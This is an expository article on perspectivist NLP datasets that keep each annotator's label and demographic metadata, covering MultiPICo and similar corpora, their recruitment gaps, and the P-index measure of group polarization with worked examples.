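# Annotator demographics in perspectivist datasets: what the metadata add and the problems of training and evaluating models with them

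## Why datasets keep every annotator's label and record who gave it

A labelled dataset is a collection of texts, images or other items that people have judged, for instance by marking a comment as offensive or a reply as ironic. Developers use these judgments to train and test machine-learning models. The people who label the items are called annotators, and many of them do it for pay on online platforms. Several annotators usually judge each item, but most published datasets carry only one label per item. Perspectivist datasets keep every annotator's label. Some also include annotator metadata, which are attributes such as gender, age, nationality, ethnicity and employment. One example is MultiPICo, a nine-language corpus of social-media posts and replies for studying irony.

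It matters whose judgments these are because developers use them to train and check AI systems. A toxicity filter learns from comments that annotators marked as toxic or acceptable. Safety classifiers, which screen what people ask a chatbot and what it answers, learn from examples labeled in much the same way. To train a chatbot, developers commonly collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores new answers by how likely people are to prefer them. The chatbot then learns to produce answers with high scores. Developers also use language models to judge other models' output, and they check those judgments against human grades.

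Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) note in *Position* that the developers of one version of GPT-3 aligned it with the preferences of 40 contractors, and warned that these were "clearly not representative of the full spectrum of people" whom the model would affect. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) worry in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* that a minority view can drop out even when people who hold it took part, because the usual methods of tuning on preferences optimise for the majority's choice.

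### How five labels become one

Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, divide the making of a dataset into six steps. The makers select texts, define the phenomenon they want to capture, and write a labelling scheme with guidelines. Several annotators then label the texts, and the makers measure how far the annotators agree and merge the labels into one aggregated label per text, usually by majority vote. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, mention other ways to remove disagreement, such as training the annotators more closely or having them discuss the labels until they reach a consensus. Voting is the fastest, cheapest and most common method.

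In an invented example, someone posts that their train is cancelled again, and a stranger replies, "Lovely morning for a walk, though." Five annotators, A1 to A5, answer whether the reply is ironic. A1, A2 and A3 say yes, and A4 and A5 say no. If the dataset keeps only the majority label, it records "ironic", just as it would if all five had said yes, and its users can't tell how close the vote was or who disagreed.

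Supporters of voting argue that the judgment of many people is usually more accurate than the judgment of one. If A4 skimmed the post and A5 misread the instructions, the vote corrects both mistakes. This works well when the question has a correct answer, such as whether an image contains a human face, an example from *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021). But Cabitza and colleagues, following a 2015 paper by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, object that voting assumes that every item has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is always bad.

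Both assumptions seem doubtful for the train reply. Khurana and colleagues describe two conditions that voting does not distinguish, ambiguity and polyphony. A text is ambiguous when the reader lacks information needed to judge it. None of the five annotators knows whether the sun was shining or whether the stranger likes walking. A text is polyphonic when several judgments are valid even though its meaning is clear. A3 and A4 might agree that the stranger was gently teasing but disagree about whether gentle teasing is irony. Khurana and colleagues give the example "I hate boomers", which everyone understands, though people disagree about whether boomers count as a target of hate speech. More context would resolve the ambiguity but not the polyphony. Offensiveness and politeness raise the same difficulty, since whether the train reply is rude depends partly on what a reader thinks strangers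 may say to someone having a bad morning.

Some dataset makers still want a single answer. A platform may need labels that follow its written policy, and Denton and colleagues note that the makers then have reason to stop annotators from drawing on their own experience. Frenda and colleagues describe a distinction that Röttger and others drew in 2022 between prescriptive annotation, which asks people to apply a given rule, and descriptive annotation, which asks what they think. Under a prescriptive scheme, a dissenting label points to a mistake or a badly worded rule, so the argument for keeping every label is strongest for descriptive tasks.

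### Four levels of release

After collecting labels, dataset makers must decide how much to publish. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, distinguish four levels of detail.

The simplest release contains only the aggregated label. A user can train a classifier on it and count how often the classifier's answers match the majority's. If the classifier answers "not ironic" for the train reply, that counts as an error, just as it would for a reply that all five annotators found ironic. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) warns that models trained and tested only on such labels may reproduce the majority's view and fail to reflect the uncertainty in the human answers.

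A dataset may instead give each text a soft label, the share of annotators who chose each answer, here 0.6 for "ironic" and 0.4 for "not ironic". Users can then measure how contested a text is, for example by the entropy of its soft label, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each answer. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the annotators split evenly; for the train reply it is 0.97.

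A user can also train a model to reproduce the split and score it by its distance from the annotators' shares. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that scored irony models this way, using the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences. A model that gives "ironic" a probability of 90% for the train reply is |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6 away from the annotators. On a graded scale, the soft label has more entries. In one of the competition's datasets, four people rated from 1 to 6 how sarcastic it is to answer "hi!" with "hi". Two chose 1, one chose 2 and one chose 3, so the soft label is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0, 0).

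Percentages from five people are coarse, since one changed label moves them by 20 points. They also don't show who chose each label, so if another reply splits 60 to 40 too, readers can't tell whether A4 and A5 dissented again or two other people did.

An annotator ID is a code, such as A4, that connects all the labels one annotator gave without naming the person. Researchers call a dataset disaggregated when it keeps every annotator's label separate. Without IDs, five separate labels for an item would show only the percentage of annotators who chose each label and how many annotators there were. With IDs, a user can compute how often each annotator sides with the majority and which annotators tend to agree with one another. A user can also check whether A4 rarely finds irony anywhere or only misses it in mild replies. This check helps to separate random lapses from what *Beyond Consensus*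 (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) calls systematic variation, which a model could learn.

Researchers can then build a model to predict A4's labels in particular. This was the other task in the competition that Leonardelli and colleagues describe. For yes-or-no labels, each system's score was the share of individual labels it got wrong. A system that predicted "ironic" for all five annotators would have an error of 2/5 on the train reply.

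The most detailed datasets link each annotator ID to demographic attributes, and sometimes to the annotator's answers to questions about their values, experience or expertise. Suppose A4 and A5 are over fifty and the other three are under thirty. Their labels on one reply can't show whether age matters, but with thousands of replies and hundreds of annotators, a user can compare how often older and younger annotators agree with the majority label. Prabhakaran and colleagues make this comparison for race, gender and political affiliation. A user can also check which groups are missing from the annotator pool, recompute the vote with each group weighted by its share of the population, or give the attributes to a model as extra input.

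Users can derive a less detailed release from a more detailed one, but they can't recover detail that was left out. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore urge dataset makers to publish annotator-level labels, preferably in anonymous form, and to let users decide whether to aggregate them. They are more cautious about demographics, which they recommend releasing only where the makers can do so responsibly.

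### Data statements and perspectivism

Datasets that keep every annotator's label and record who gave it draw on two proposals. One, from Bender and Friedman (2018) in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, is that language datasets should come with a data statement, a structured description of whose language the dataset contains, who annotated it and how the texts came about. Bender and Friedman ask for the annotators' age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and training in linguistics or another relevant discipline. They argued that people's social position affects how they perceive what they are labelling. They also worried that a system built on data from one population might fail or do harm when used on another. To reduce the risk to annotators' privacy, which is greatest in small groups, they suggested asking for permission and giving ranges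 instead of exact values.

A data statement describes the annotator pool as a whole. A reader might learn from it that a tenth of the annotators were over sixty, but not whether those annotators labeled differently from the rest. To find that out, the reader needs metadata attached to individual labels.

The other proposal is to treat disagreement between labels on subjective tasks as information to keep. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) named this approach perspectivism in the first version of *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. Weak perspectivists collect many judgments per item but may still reduce them to one label, while strong perspectivists keep all the labels through training and testing. The easiest strong method needs no new algorithm. The training set contains the train reply five times, labelled "ironic" three times and "not ironic"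 twice. Basile and colleagues extend the argument to tasks that look objective, including medical diagnosis, and they want developers to be able to ask "whose opinion is the model relying on in its prediction?"

Basile and colleagues also acknowledge drawbacks. Using more annotators takes more money and time, and standard learning methods expect one answer per item. Testing is also harder without an agreed answer to test against. Some dissenting labels are simply mistakes. Basile and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem and ask whether it is always possible.

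This programme does not strictly require demographics. Basile and colleagues recommend annotators of varied origin, culture and skill, but the details they suggest reporting, such as profession, expertise and pay, do not include age or gender. Those two come from work on dataset documentation. The two lines of work have since joined. The NLPerspectives workshop, held every year since 2022, presents strong perspectivism as extending the spirit of data statements beyond documentation to modelling, evaluation and explanation.

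### Auditing and prediction

Researchers claim two uses for annotator metadata: auditing, which means checking whom a dataset or a model trained on it represents, and prediction, which means using a person's attributes to help guess which label that person will give. Frenda and colleagues make the same distinction between perspective-based analysis and perspective-aware models. Prabhakaran and colleagues argue for demographic metadata on the basis of auditing, while their argument about modelling mainly supports keeping individual labels. Khurana and colleagues hold that modelling one annotator's opinion would require both demographic information and enough labels from that annotator.

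An audit relies on differences between group averages and needs enough annotators in each group to estimate them, while prediction needs an attribute that improves the guess about one person. Suppose 65% of younger annotators and 55% of older ones call a certain reply ironic, and the dataset has equal numbers of both. The gap should matter to an auditor, because a pool of only young annotators would overstate how ironic readers in general find the reply. But a model predicting one annotator's label should guess "ironic" for young and old alike, and it will be right 60% of the time with or without their ages. Adding age as an input would make its probabilities slightly more accurate but wouldn't change its guesses.

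If the training data already include two hundred labels from A4, A4's age can improve predictions only where those labels leave A4's judgment uncertain. For an annotator with no labels in the training data, demographic attributes may be the only information available. An auditor also couldn't judge the makeup of the annotator pool from prediction accuracy, because a model could reproduce every annotator's labels perfectly even if nobody in the pool was over sixty.

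## What MultiPICo and similar corpora record about annotators, and whom they leave out

Of the 506 people who labelled MultiPICo's texts, 13 were 58 or older, and none of those 13 worked on the Italian, Dutch, Hindi or Portuguese part. Users can find this out because Casola, Frenda and colleagues (2024) published the annotators' attributes together with their labels. Nobody recorded how the annotators vote or whether they are religious.

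### From posts to labels

MultiPICo's design comes from *EPIC* (Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023), a corpus of short social-media conversations in five regional varieties of English, with annotators recruited from the five matching countries. Pairing texts and readers by country lets researchers check whether, for example, Indian readers notice irony in an Indian reply that readers elsewhere miss. MultiPICo extends this to nine languages and 25 varieties: five each of English, Spanish and Arabic, three of German, two each of French and Portuguese, and one each of Italian, Dutch and Hindi.

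Casola and colleagues took the 18,778 pairs of posts and replies from Reddit (8,956) and Twitter (9,822). On Reddit they inferred the language variety from the forum, so a comment in r/ireland counted as Irish English and one in r/AskReddit, a general forum, as US English. On Twitter they used location data. Some varieties were scarce. The Yemeni texts, for example, have only 428 labels, compared with roughly 2,500 for each of the other four Arabic varieties.

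Casola and colleagues then hired annotators on Prolific, an online platform where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Applicants needed a completion rate of at least 99% and had to be native speakers of the language. Within each language, the researchers wanted a balance of men and women and about 24 people per national variety, or about 15 for English. They assumed that a native speaker from a given country speaks that country's variety. Annotators also judged texts from other countries, so Mexicans labelled both Mexican and Argentinean replies.

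The task consisted of 200 pairs, took about two hours and paid roughly £9 an hour. The instructions defined irony as conveying the opposite of the literal meaning and gave one ironic and one plain reply to the same post as examples. Annotators were to mark irony as they perceived it, which makes this descriptive annotation, although the definition may have influenced people who use the word more loosely.

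To catch careless workers, Casola and colleagues mixed in questions that told the annotator which answer to give. Each annotator had a 1% chance of getting one. If that chance applied to every pair, the average annotator saw two such questions and about 13% of annotators saw none. Casola and colleagues removed the labels of the 13 people who answered fewer than half of these questions correctly. The check probably caught the worst cases, but it can't show whether any particular dissenting label was given carefully.

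The 506 people who remained gave 94,342 labels, about five per pair. They called 32% of the replies ironic, ranging from 27% in Dutch to 38% in Portuguese.

For Arabic, Prolific didn't have enough workers from Egypt, Iraq, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and Yemen, so Casola and colleagues dropped the nationality condition and accepted any native speaker. They ended up with 46 men, 21 women and one person who preferred not to give a gender. The purpose of EPIC's design was to have texts and annotators from the same countries. The Arabic texts still come from five countries, but their annotators were not selected to match.

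### The attributes and their gaps

Casola and colleagues selected annotators by native language, nationality and gender. All other information about the annotators came from the platform's records and used the platform's categories. The researchers noticed the imbalances only when they analysed the finished corpus.

| Attribute | Annotators in each category | No information |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 274 male, 230 female | 2 (one preferred not to say) |
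| Generation | 162 Gen Z (up to 26), 260 Gen Y (26 to 41), 66 Gen X (42 to 57), 13 Baby Boomers (58 and over) | 5 |
| Ethnicity | 315 White, 64 Mixed, 44 Asian, 13 Black, 66 Other | 4 |
| Student status | 165 students, 260 non-students | 81 |
| Employment | 178 full-time, 74 part-time, 74 unemployed and looking for work, 24 not in paid work, 11 about to start a job, 36 other | 109 |
| Nationality | About 24 people per variety, about 15 for English; no selection by country for Arabic | – |

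The pool is young, with more than four in five annotators under 42 and students making up 39% of those whose student status is known. The amount of missing metadata also varies by language. A comparison of students with non-students must leave out 17 of the 70 German-language annotators but only one of the 24 Italian-language annotators, because their student status is unknown. Employment status is missing for more than a fifth of all annotators.

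Gender has only two usable values. Casola and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation and say they want to include non-binary annotators in future work. Users can't tell whether any of the current annotators are non-binary.

The ethnic categories fit speakers of some languages poorly. "Other" is the most common entry among the Arabic speakers, covering 31 of 68, and it also covers 27 of the 122 Spanish speakers. (The breakdown by language adds up to 72 people under "Other" instead of 66. The error seems to be in the Hindi column, which lists 30 people for 24 annotators.) Comparing "White" with "Other" across the whole corpus would therefore partly mean comparing languages.

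### Six other corpora

Records of this kind are still unusual. Pei and Jurgens, in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, cite a 2020 review of 63 offensive-language datasets, only 12 of which included detailed information about the annotators. Xu and Jurgens note that more such data have appeared since 2024.

Pei and Jurgens built one of the exceptions, POPQUORN. They had people rate how offensive Reddit comments are and how polite emails are, rewrite emails more politely, and answer reading-comprehension questions. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) contains annotators' answers to ten questions about each comment, from its sentiment to whether it supports genocide. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz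 and colleagues, 2024) compares judgments of offensiveness across 21 countries.

Two recent corpora cover other phenomena. *P1SCO* (Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello, 2026) records which of ten social dimensions, such as support, conflict or romance, a comment expresses. *That is Unacceptable* (Lo, Araque and colleagues, 2025) studies "canceling", the public shaming of celebrities. Annotators for its corpus, CADE, judged whether YouTube comments attacked or defended one of six celebrities, and how acceptable the comments were.

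| Corpus | Size | Recruitment | Attributes of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN | 1,484 annotators, 45,000 annotations | Prolific; samples matched to the US population by sex, age and race | Gender, age, race, education |
| DICES | 173 raters for 990 conversations; 123 raters for 350 conversations | Larger set: US and India. Smaller set: US only, equal targets for 12 groups by age and ethnicity | Gender, age group, race or ethnicity, country |
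| Measuring Hate Speech | 11,143 annotators, 50,070 comments | Amazon Mechanical Turk, a paid-task platform; US only | Race, gender, transgender identity, sexual orientation, religion, politics, education, income, age |
| D3CODE | 4,309 annotators, 4,554 comments | Online survey panel; quotas by region, gender and age; fluent English | Country, gender, age, self-rated social status, moral values |
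| P1SCO | 543 annotators, 28,775 annotations | Prolific; UK and US | Gender, age, nationality, ethnicity, education, politics, personality |
| CADE | 57 annotators, 11,935 annotations | Unpaid students, activists and researchers | Gender, generation, nationality, ethnicity, first language, education, employment, moral values |

The number of annotators per text matters as much as the total number of annotators. Every rater in the smaller DICES set judged all 350 conversations, and 104 raters remained after Aroyo and colleagues removed careless ones, so a user can compare 23 Black and 25 White raters on the same conversation. MultiPICo has five labels per pair, so comparing groups requires pooling many pairs. Collecting so many ratings per conversation, as DICES does, limits the variety of material. Aroyo and colleagues concede that even their two sets together, 1,340 conversations, may be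 too few to show how disagreement depends on content.

Three of the corpora also record annotators' moral values or personality. Davani and colleagues argue that people in the same demographic group can hold different values, so they gave their annotators a 36-statement questionnaire about moral concerns such as care, equality, loyalty and purity. Lo and colleagues used a related 30-item questionnaire, and Cercas Curry and colleagues used a ten-question personality test. Lo and colleagues found no significant relationship between their annotators' moral scores and gender, age or role. This suggests the questionnaire measures something the demographic questions don't capture, although a sample of 57 people was large enough to detect only fairly strong relationships.

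### Paid workers standing in for nations

About 24 Prolific workers represent Brazil in MultiPICo, and about as many represent Austria. They are not a random sample of either country, since all of them had time for a two-hour online task and were willing to do it for £9 an hour. The requirement that annotators be native speakers narrows the English part further. Its Indian annotators grew up speaking English, which is true of only a small minority of Indians who use the language.

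Requiring a 99% completion rate may exclude people for reasons unrelated to how well they read. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or had gone unpaid, and says that unclear instructions are often to blame. If rejected work counts against the rate, some workers are excluded because a requester wrote unclear instructions.

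The makeup of these crowds also varies by region. According to Díaz and colleagues, women make up over 60% of annotators in the United States, while men are the majority in most of the world. Online crowds in the Global South over-represent educated young men from the upper ranks of local society.

D3CODE's numbers fit that pattern. Davani and colleagues capped men and women each at 60% of a region's annotators. Men made up 59% in the Arab countries and 58% in sub-Saharan Africa, and women made up 59% in North America. These shares are close to the cap and lean the way one would expect, so the imbalance would probably have been larger without it. They also required a high level of English everywhere, so their Brazilian and Egyptian annotators represent only the people in those countries who read English well.

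Hiring more annotators doesn't remove the demographic skew. Measuring Hate Speech has 22 times as many annotators as MultiPICo, yet over 80% of them were White and nearly half had some graduate education. A larger pool does help with small groups, since one per cent of the Measuring Hate Speech annotators is still more than a hundred people.

### One person as a group

When the annotator pool is small, a demographic group may contain only one person. In MultiPICo, only one Italian annotator and one Portuguese-speaking annotator are known to be 42 or over. The older Italian can have labelled only about 200 of the 1,000 Italian texts, so the other 800 have no label from anyone known to be in that age group. Casola and colleagues later compared ChatGPT's answers with those of "old" Italian readers, a group that consisted of this one person.

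Weighting the age groups by their share of the population wouldn't help. Most Italian adults are over 42, so in a weighted vote on any text this annotator labelled, their answer would outweigh those of all the younger annotators combined. If this annotator has an unusual sense of irony, the weighted corpus will make it look typical of Italians over 42.

The problem grows when a user combines attributes. Splitting MultiPICo's 506 annotators by variety, gender and generation produces 200 cells, and the 13 Baby Boomers can fill at most 13 of their generation's 50. The corpus also has only 13 Black annotators, spread over five languages, and Casola and colleagues call the ethnicity results for French and Dutch uncertain because the groups are so unequal.

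Pei and Jurgens dropped rare categories from their analysis of offensiveness ratings, which excluded 16 of 262 annotators, including the only person who had chosen "other" for education. This makes statistical sense, because one member isn't enough to estimate a group's tendency. But an analysis that leaves out the rarest groups can't show whether the corpus treats them fairly.

### Questions nobody asked

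In one MultiPICo pair, a post announces that a campaign has again raised more money than Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas. The reply is that money won't get you elected. A supporter and an opponent of Abbott might well disagree about whether that reply is a sneer or plain advice. The corpus doesn't include the annotators' politics, so no one can check whether their labels differed along political lines.

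Of the seven corpora, only Measuring Hate Speech and P1SCO record annotators' politics, and only Measuring Hate Speech records their religion and sexual orientation. None records caste. Davani and colleagues say they left out caste because they kept to categories that people recognise in most countries, and sexual orientation because they considered it too sensitive to ask about. The corpora record class only indirectly, through measures such as income, education, employment or where annotators place themselves on a social ladder.

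Disability is a stranger omission, because Sachdeva and colleagues asked annotators to mark comments aimed at disabled people but didn't ask whether the annotators were disabled themselves. Users of the dataset therefore can't test whether disabled annotators judge those comments differently. Many of the annotators may be disabled. Díaz and colleagues report that health problems and disability are among the reasons people take up crowdwork, since many people with these conditions can only work from home.

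### Categories that do not travel

Other recorded attributes mean different things in different places. MultiPICo lists 66 of its 70 German-language annotators and 20 of its 68 Arabic speakers as "White". The label probably does not describe a comparable social position in Vienna and Cairo, or separate the groups whose experiences differ most within Germany. POPQUORN avoids this problem by covering only one country and using categories based on the US census.

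The larger DICES set has 93 raters in India and 80 in the United States. It lists 66 of these 173 raters as multiracial, the largest category in its breakdown by race. Aroyo and colleagues instead analyse the smaller set, whose raters are all American. Users of the larger set should be cautious about treating "multiracial" as one group across both countries.

Political affiliation is also hard to compare across countries. Cercas Curry and colleagues reduced British and American affiliations to left, centre and right, but a centrist in one country may hold views that would count as left-wing in the other. Any difference between the groups therefore mixes the effects of ideology and nationality.

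More open answers are harder to compare. Lo and colleagues list 48 White annotators and one "Caucasian", and under nationality they count one Iranian and one "Persian" separately. These entries seem to be the annotators' own words. Keeping them respects how people describe themselves, but someone has to decide which answers belong together before groups can be compared.

### Quotas and their limits

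Dataset makers can set quotas before recruiting. For D3CODE, Davani and colleagues sought at least 500 people in each of eight regions and at least 100 in each country. They also wanted at least 15% of annotators in every region to be 50 or older, because older people use crowdwork platforms less but are affected by the same technology.

Davani and colleagues missed their country target in South Korea and Qatar. The regional counts also imply that people over 50 made up only 13% of annotators in Latin America and 10% in sub-Saharan Africa. Older annotators chose "I do not understand this message" slightly more often than younger ones, and Davani and colleagues excluded those answers from their later analyses.

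Davani and colleagues judged it unsafe in many countries to collect information on non-binary gender, so they offered the option but set quotas only for men and women. Across all eight regions, 41 of 4,309 annotators fall outside those two categories, including people who declined to answer, and one of the 41 is in the Indian region.

Dataset creators also have to choose between a sample that mirrors the population and one with equal groups. Pei and Jurgens mirrored the US population. A minority that makes up 1% of the country would supply two or three of the 262 people who rated offensiveness, too few to draw conclusions about the group. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal groups in the smaller DICES set, with ten people in each combination of three age bands and four ethnic groups. This makes comparisons between groups more reliable, but the unweighted average of all ratings no longer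 estimates what the American public thinks.

Recruiting equal-sized groups of annotators is practical only if there are few groups. Aroyo and colleagues say they simplified the categories partly to make recruitment easier, which is why everyone in Generation X or older forms a single age group.

Quality checks can later undo part of the balance. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They lost six of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters, and 49 of the remaining 104 raters were from Generation Z. Sachdeva and colleagues removed a larger share, going from 11,143 annotators to 8,472. One reason for removal was marking too few target groups in comments known to have a target. Most people who fail such a test are probably careless, but some may see fewer attacks than the researchers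 do.

Missing answers are easier to reduce. Pei and Jurgens asked annotators about themselves after the task, let them decline or describe their identity in their own words, and explained why they were asking. In the offensiveness task, over 95% filled in the questionnaire. Cercas Curry and colleagues also asked annotators directly, then checked their answers against their Prolific profiles for inconsistencies. Both methods take more of the annotators' time and require them to disclose more than using platform profiles alone does.

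### Recruiting from communities

The experience relevant to an annotation task does not always follow demographic lines. Díaz and colleagues give an example from Chicago, where researchers needed labels for Twitter images posted by young people involved with gangs. Annotators with ties to the community, who knew the local language and conflicts, labeled the images significantly differently from graduate students of social work who had trained for the task. A demographic quota for race or age could easily have missed that knowledge. Díaz and colleagues therefore treat lived experience as a kind of expertise and suggest recruiting for it directly.

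Lo and colleagues did something similar for CADE. They approached 30 students, 17 activists against online discrimination and 10 researchers, all interested in the subject. They explained the project's aims, had everyone fill in the moral questionnaire and label about 210 comments, and then asked for feedback on the labelling scheme and on possible uses of the data. Students and activists also discussed the first results in focus groups. The Prolific workers who spent two hours labelling irony for MultiPICo had no comparable part in shaping the dataset.

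The resulting pool is much narrower than a platform sample. Of the 57 annotators, 38 were Italian, 54 belonged to the two youngest generations and 52 had a university degree. Only one was Black, although canceling began in the informal community of Black users on Twitter and several of the celebrities are Black. Lo and colleagues recruited people who were interested in the problem, but acknowledge that most of them had experienced cancel culture as spectators.

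CADE also paid none of its participants, so its pool contains only people who could afford to volunteer. Paying them would be fairer, but it would add to the cost of a project that already needs meetings and focus groups. Díaz and colleagues also warn of "predatory inclusion", in which a project takes labels from a marginalised group without considering how it collects and uses the data, and can leave the group worse off.

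### Documenting the choices

Dataset makers who can't fix an imbalance can at least report it. Díaz and colleagues wrote a set of questions for this purpose, called CrowdWorkSheets. The questions cover how the makers framed the task, chose the annotators and the platform, analysed the labels, and plan to release and maintain the data. Bender and Friedman's data statement describes who the annotators were, while many of the CrowdWorkSheets questions are about why the makers' choice of annotators was justified.

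Some of the questions are uncomfortable for a dataset's makers, who have to say which perspectives they wanted to privilege, whether any would be harmful to include, and how they screened those out. They also have to say whether the pool represents the communities that a model trained on the data would affect. For MultiPICo, they would have to list older readers in at least four languages as a gap. Other questions concern the annotators' own interests, such as what they earned, whether they knew how the data would be published, and whether they can withdraw their data later.

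Díaz and colleagues describe a hypothetical collection of 20,000 tweets labelled for toxicity. Its makers recruit people who have experienced online harassment and aim for at least 10% of annotators to be over 65. They also reject anyone who does not label certain tweets as toxic, to keep out members of hateful communities. This last step selects annotators by their opinions about toxicity, which is what they are asked to judge, and a user could not tell this from the pool's demographics alone.

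Filling in the sheets takes time, and they only help people who read them. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes a format that software can also read, with a field for annotator demographics, and uses DICES as an example. The DICES entry can report gender, race and age group because Aroyo and colleagues asked annotators about them. MultiPICo has no data on its annotators' religion, so no format can report it, and asking now would mean finding 506 people who may have left the platform years ago.

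## Statistical evidence on whether demographic groups label differently

Annotators can disagree without their demographic groups disagreeing. When three people out of five call a reply ironic, the split may follow gender, age, or no recorded trait. To test whether groups differ, some researchers score how closely the labels on each text divide by group, and others compare the groups' average labels over many texts. Most of them find differences, usually small ones.

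### Working out the P-index

Casola and colleagues scored the replies in MultiPICo with the polarization index, or P-index. Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2021), in *Whose Opinions Matter?*, describe this measure, which they had introduced in 2019. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high when each group agrees internally while the annotators as a whole do not. For a text whose annotators fall into k groups,

P = [a(G₁) + … + a(Gₖ)]/k × [1 − a(G)],

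where a(G₁) is the agreement within the first group and a(G) is the agreement among all the annotators together.

Agreement is calculated from the chi-square statistic, which here measures how far the labels depart from an even split. Each answer contributes the squared difference between the number of annotators who chose it and the number an even split would give, divided by the even-split number. Chi-square is the sum of these contributions, and dividing it by the number of labels gives the agreement score. With yes-or-no labels, the score equals the squared difference between the two shares and ranges from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity.

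In the train example, A1, A2 and A3 called the reply ironic, but A4 and A5 did not. If A1 and A2 are women and the others are men, the women agree completely, so their agreement is 1. The men split one to two, so their agreement is (2/3 − 1/3)² = 0.11. All five annotators split three to two, so the overall agreement is (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04. The P-index is therefore (1 + 0.11)/2 × (1 − 0.04) = 0.53, the score that Akhtar and colleagues report for an item with the same pattern.

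Anyone who follows the formula printed in the MultiPICo paper will get 0.02 instead. Casola and colleagues print agreement as one minus chi-square over the number of annotators, which reverses the scale. Their examples show that the "one minus" is a misprint. In one, six annotators all call a reply ironic, and P is 0. In the other, two men call a reply ironic and two women do not, and P is 1. The printed formula gives 0 for both replies, but without the "one minus" it gives 0 and 1. Akhtar and colleagues print the same "one minus" and leave it out of their worked examples. Balestrucci, Oliverio and colleagues (2025) print the formula correctly in *Towards a Perspectivist Understanding of Irony through Rhetorical Figures*. The published scores are probably correct, since the examples match the correct formula.

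A more serious problem is that the index tends to be higher for small groups. A group of one always has an agreement of 1. If people labelled by tossing a coin, the average agreement in a group of n would be 1/n, which is 0.5 for two people and 0.2 for five. Suppose the five annotators of the train reply all had different employment statuses. Each would form a group of one and P would be 0.96, even though no group contained two people to compare. An attribute with many categories will therefore tend to score higher than one with two.

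Casola and colleagues deal with this by comparing each real score with the scores of random groups of the same sizes. There are ten ways to pick two of the five annotators as the "women". Six of them give a P-index of 0.05, three give 0.53 and one gives 0.96, for an average of 0.29. The real score of 0.53 is well above that average, but four of the ten splits score at least that high, so a single reply is weak evidence that women and men label differently.

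Akhtar and colleagues also use the index on datasets without annotator metadata. They try every way of splitting the annotators into two groups and keep the split with the highest average score. Groups chosen this way are bound to look polarized, so their scores are not evidence about demographics.

### Polarization in MultiPICo

The table gives the average P-index for the real groups, then for random groups, then the percentage by which the real score is higher. Casola and colleagues calculated the percentages from unrounded scores, so they don't always match the rounded scores shown.

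| Language | Gender | Generation | Nationality | Ethnicity | Student status | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.18 / 0.16 (15.7%) | 0.19 / 0.17 (14.5%) | – | 0.24 / 0.22 (9.1%) | 0.18 / 0.17 (3.3%) | 0.26 / 0.23 (13.8%) |
| Dutch | 0.17 / 0.17 (−0.4%) | 0.18 / 0.18 (−2.1%) | – | 0.22 / 0.15 (44.2%) | 0.19 / 0.17 (12.3%) | 0.23 / 0.19 (21.0%) |
| English | 0.22 / 0.20 (12.4%) | 0.25 / 0.21 (16.9%) | 0.26 / 0.25 (4.1%) | 0.25 / 0.21 (21.5%) | 0.23 / 0.21 (11.6%) | 0.27 / 0.24 (12.2%) |
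| French | 0.19 / 0.16 (13.7%) | 0.21 / 0.19 (12.2%) | 0.20 / 0.17 (19.5%) | 0.24 / 0.17 (44.0%) | 0.19 / 0.17 (11.5%) | 0.24 / 0.19 (27.3%) |
| German | 0.19 / 0.17 (13.5%) | 0.22 / 0.19 (12.1%) | 0.21 / 0.20 (3.7%) | 0.21 / 0.19 (8.5%) | 0.20 / 0.19 (3.4%) | 0.25 / 0.23 (9.5%) |
| Hindi | 0.26 / 0.23 (15.4%) | 0.25 / 0.24 (1.0%) | – | – | 0.26 / 0.23 (12.9%) | 0.30 / 0.27 (9.4%) |
| Italian | 0.17 / 0.16 (3.8%) | 0.18 / 0.16 (14.1%) | – | – | 0.20 / 0.15 (27.2%) | 0.18 / 0.19 (−5.0%) |
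| Portuguese | 0.22 / 0.20 (7.7%) | 0.24 / 0.21 (15.3%) | 0.23 / 0.20 (13.9%) | 0.25 / 0.20 (23.2%) | 0.24 / 0.20 (20.4%) | 0.26 / 0.24 (9.0%) |
| Spanish | 0.21 / 0.19 (7.0%) | 0.23 / 0.21 (12.3%) | 0.25 / 0.24 (4.0%) | 0.24 / 0.21 (15.9%) | 0.23 / 0.21 (12.1%) | 0.25 / 0.24 (3.1%) |

The real groups score higher than random groups in 45 of the 48 comparisons, but usually by only 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Percentages make these differences look larger. Arabic speakers grouped by generation score 0.19 against 0.17 for random groups, which Casola and colleagues report as a 14.5% difference. They call the two largest gaps, 0.07 for ethnicity in Dutch and French, uncertain. Of the 25 Dutch annotators, 22 are White, which leaves one group of two people and another of one.

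The random scores also show how much group size matters. Employment has the most categories, and its random score is higher than gender's in every language. Much of employment's lead in the real scores comes from its smaller groups, so those scores alone don't show that employment divides people most.

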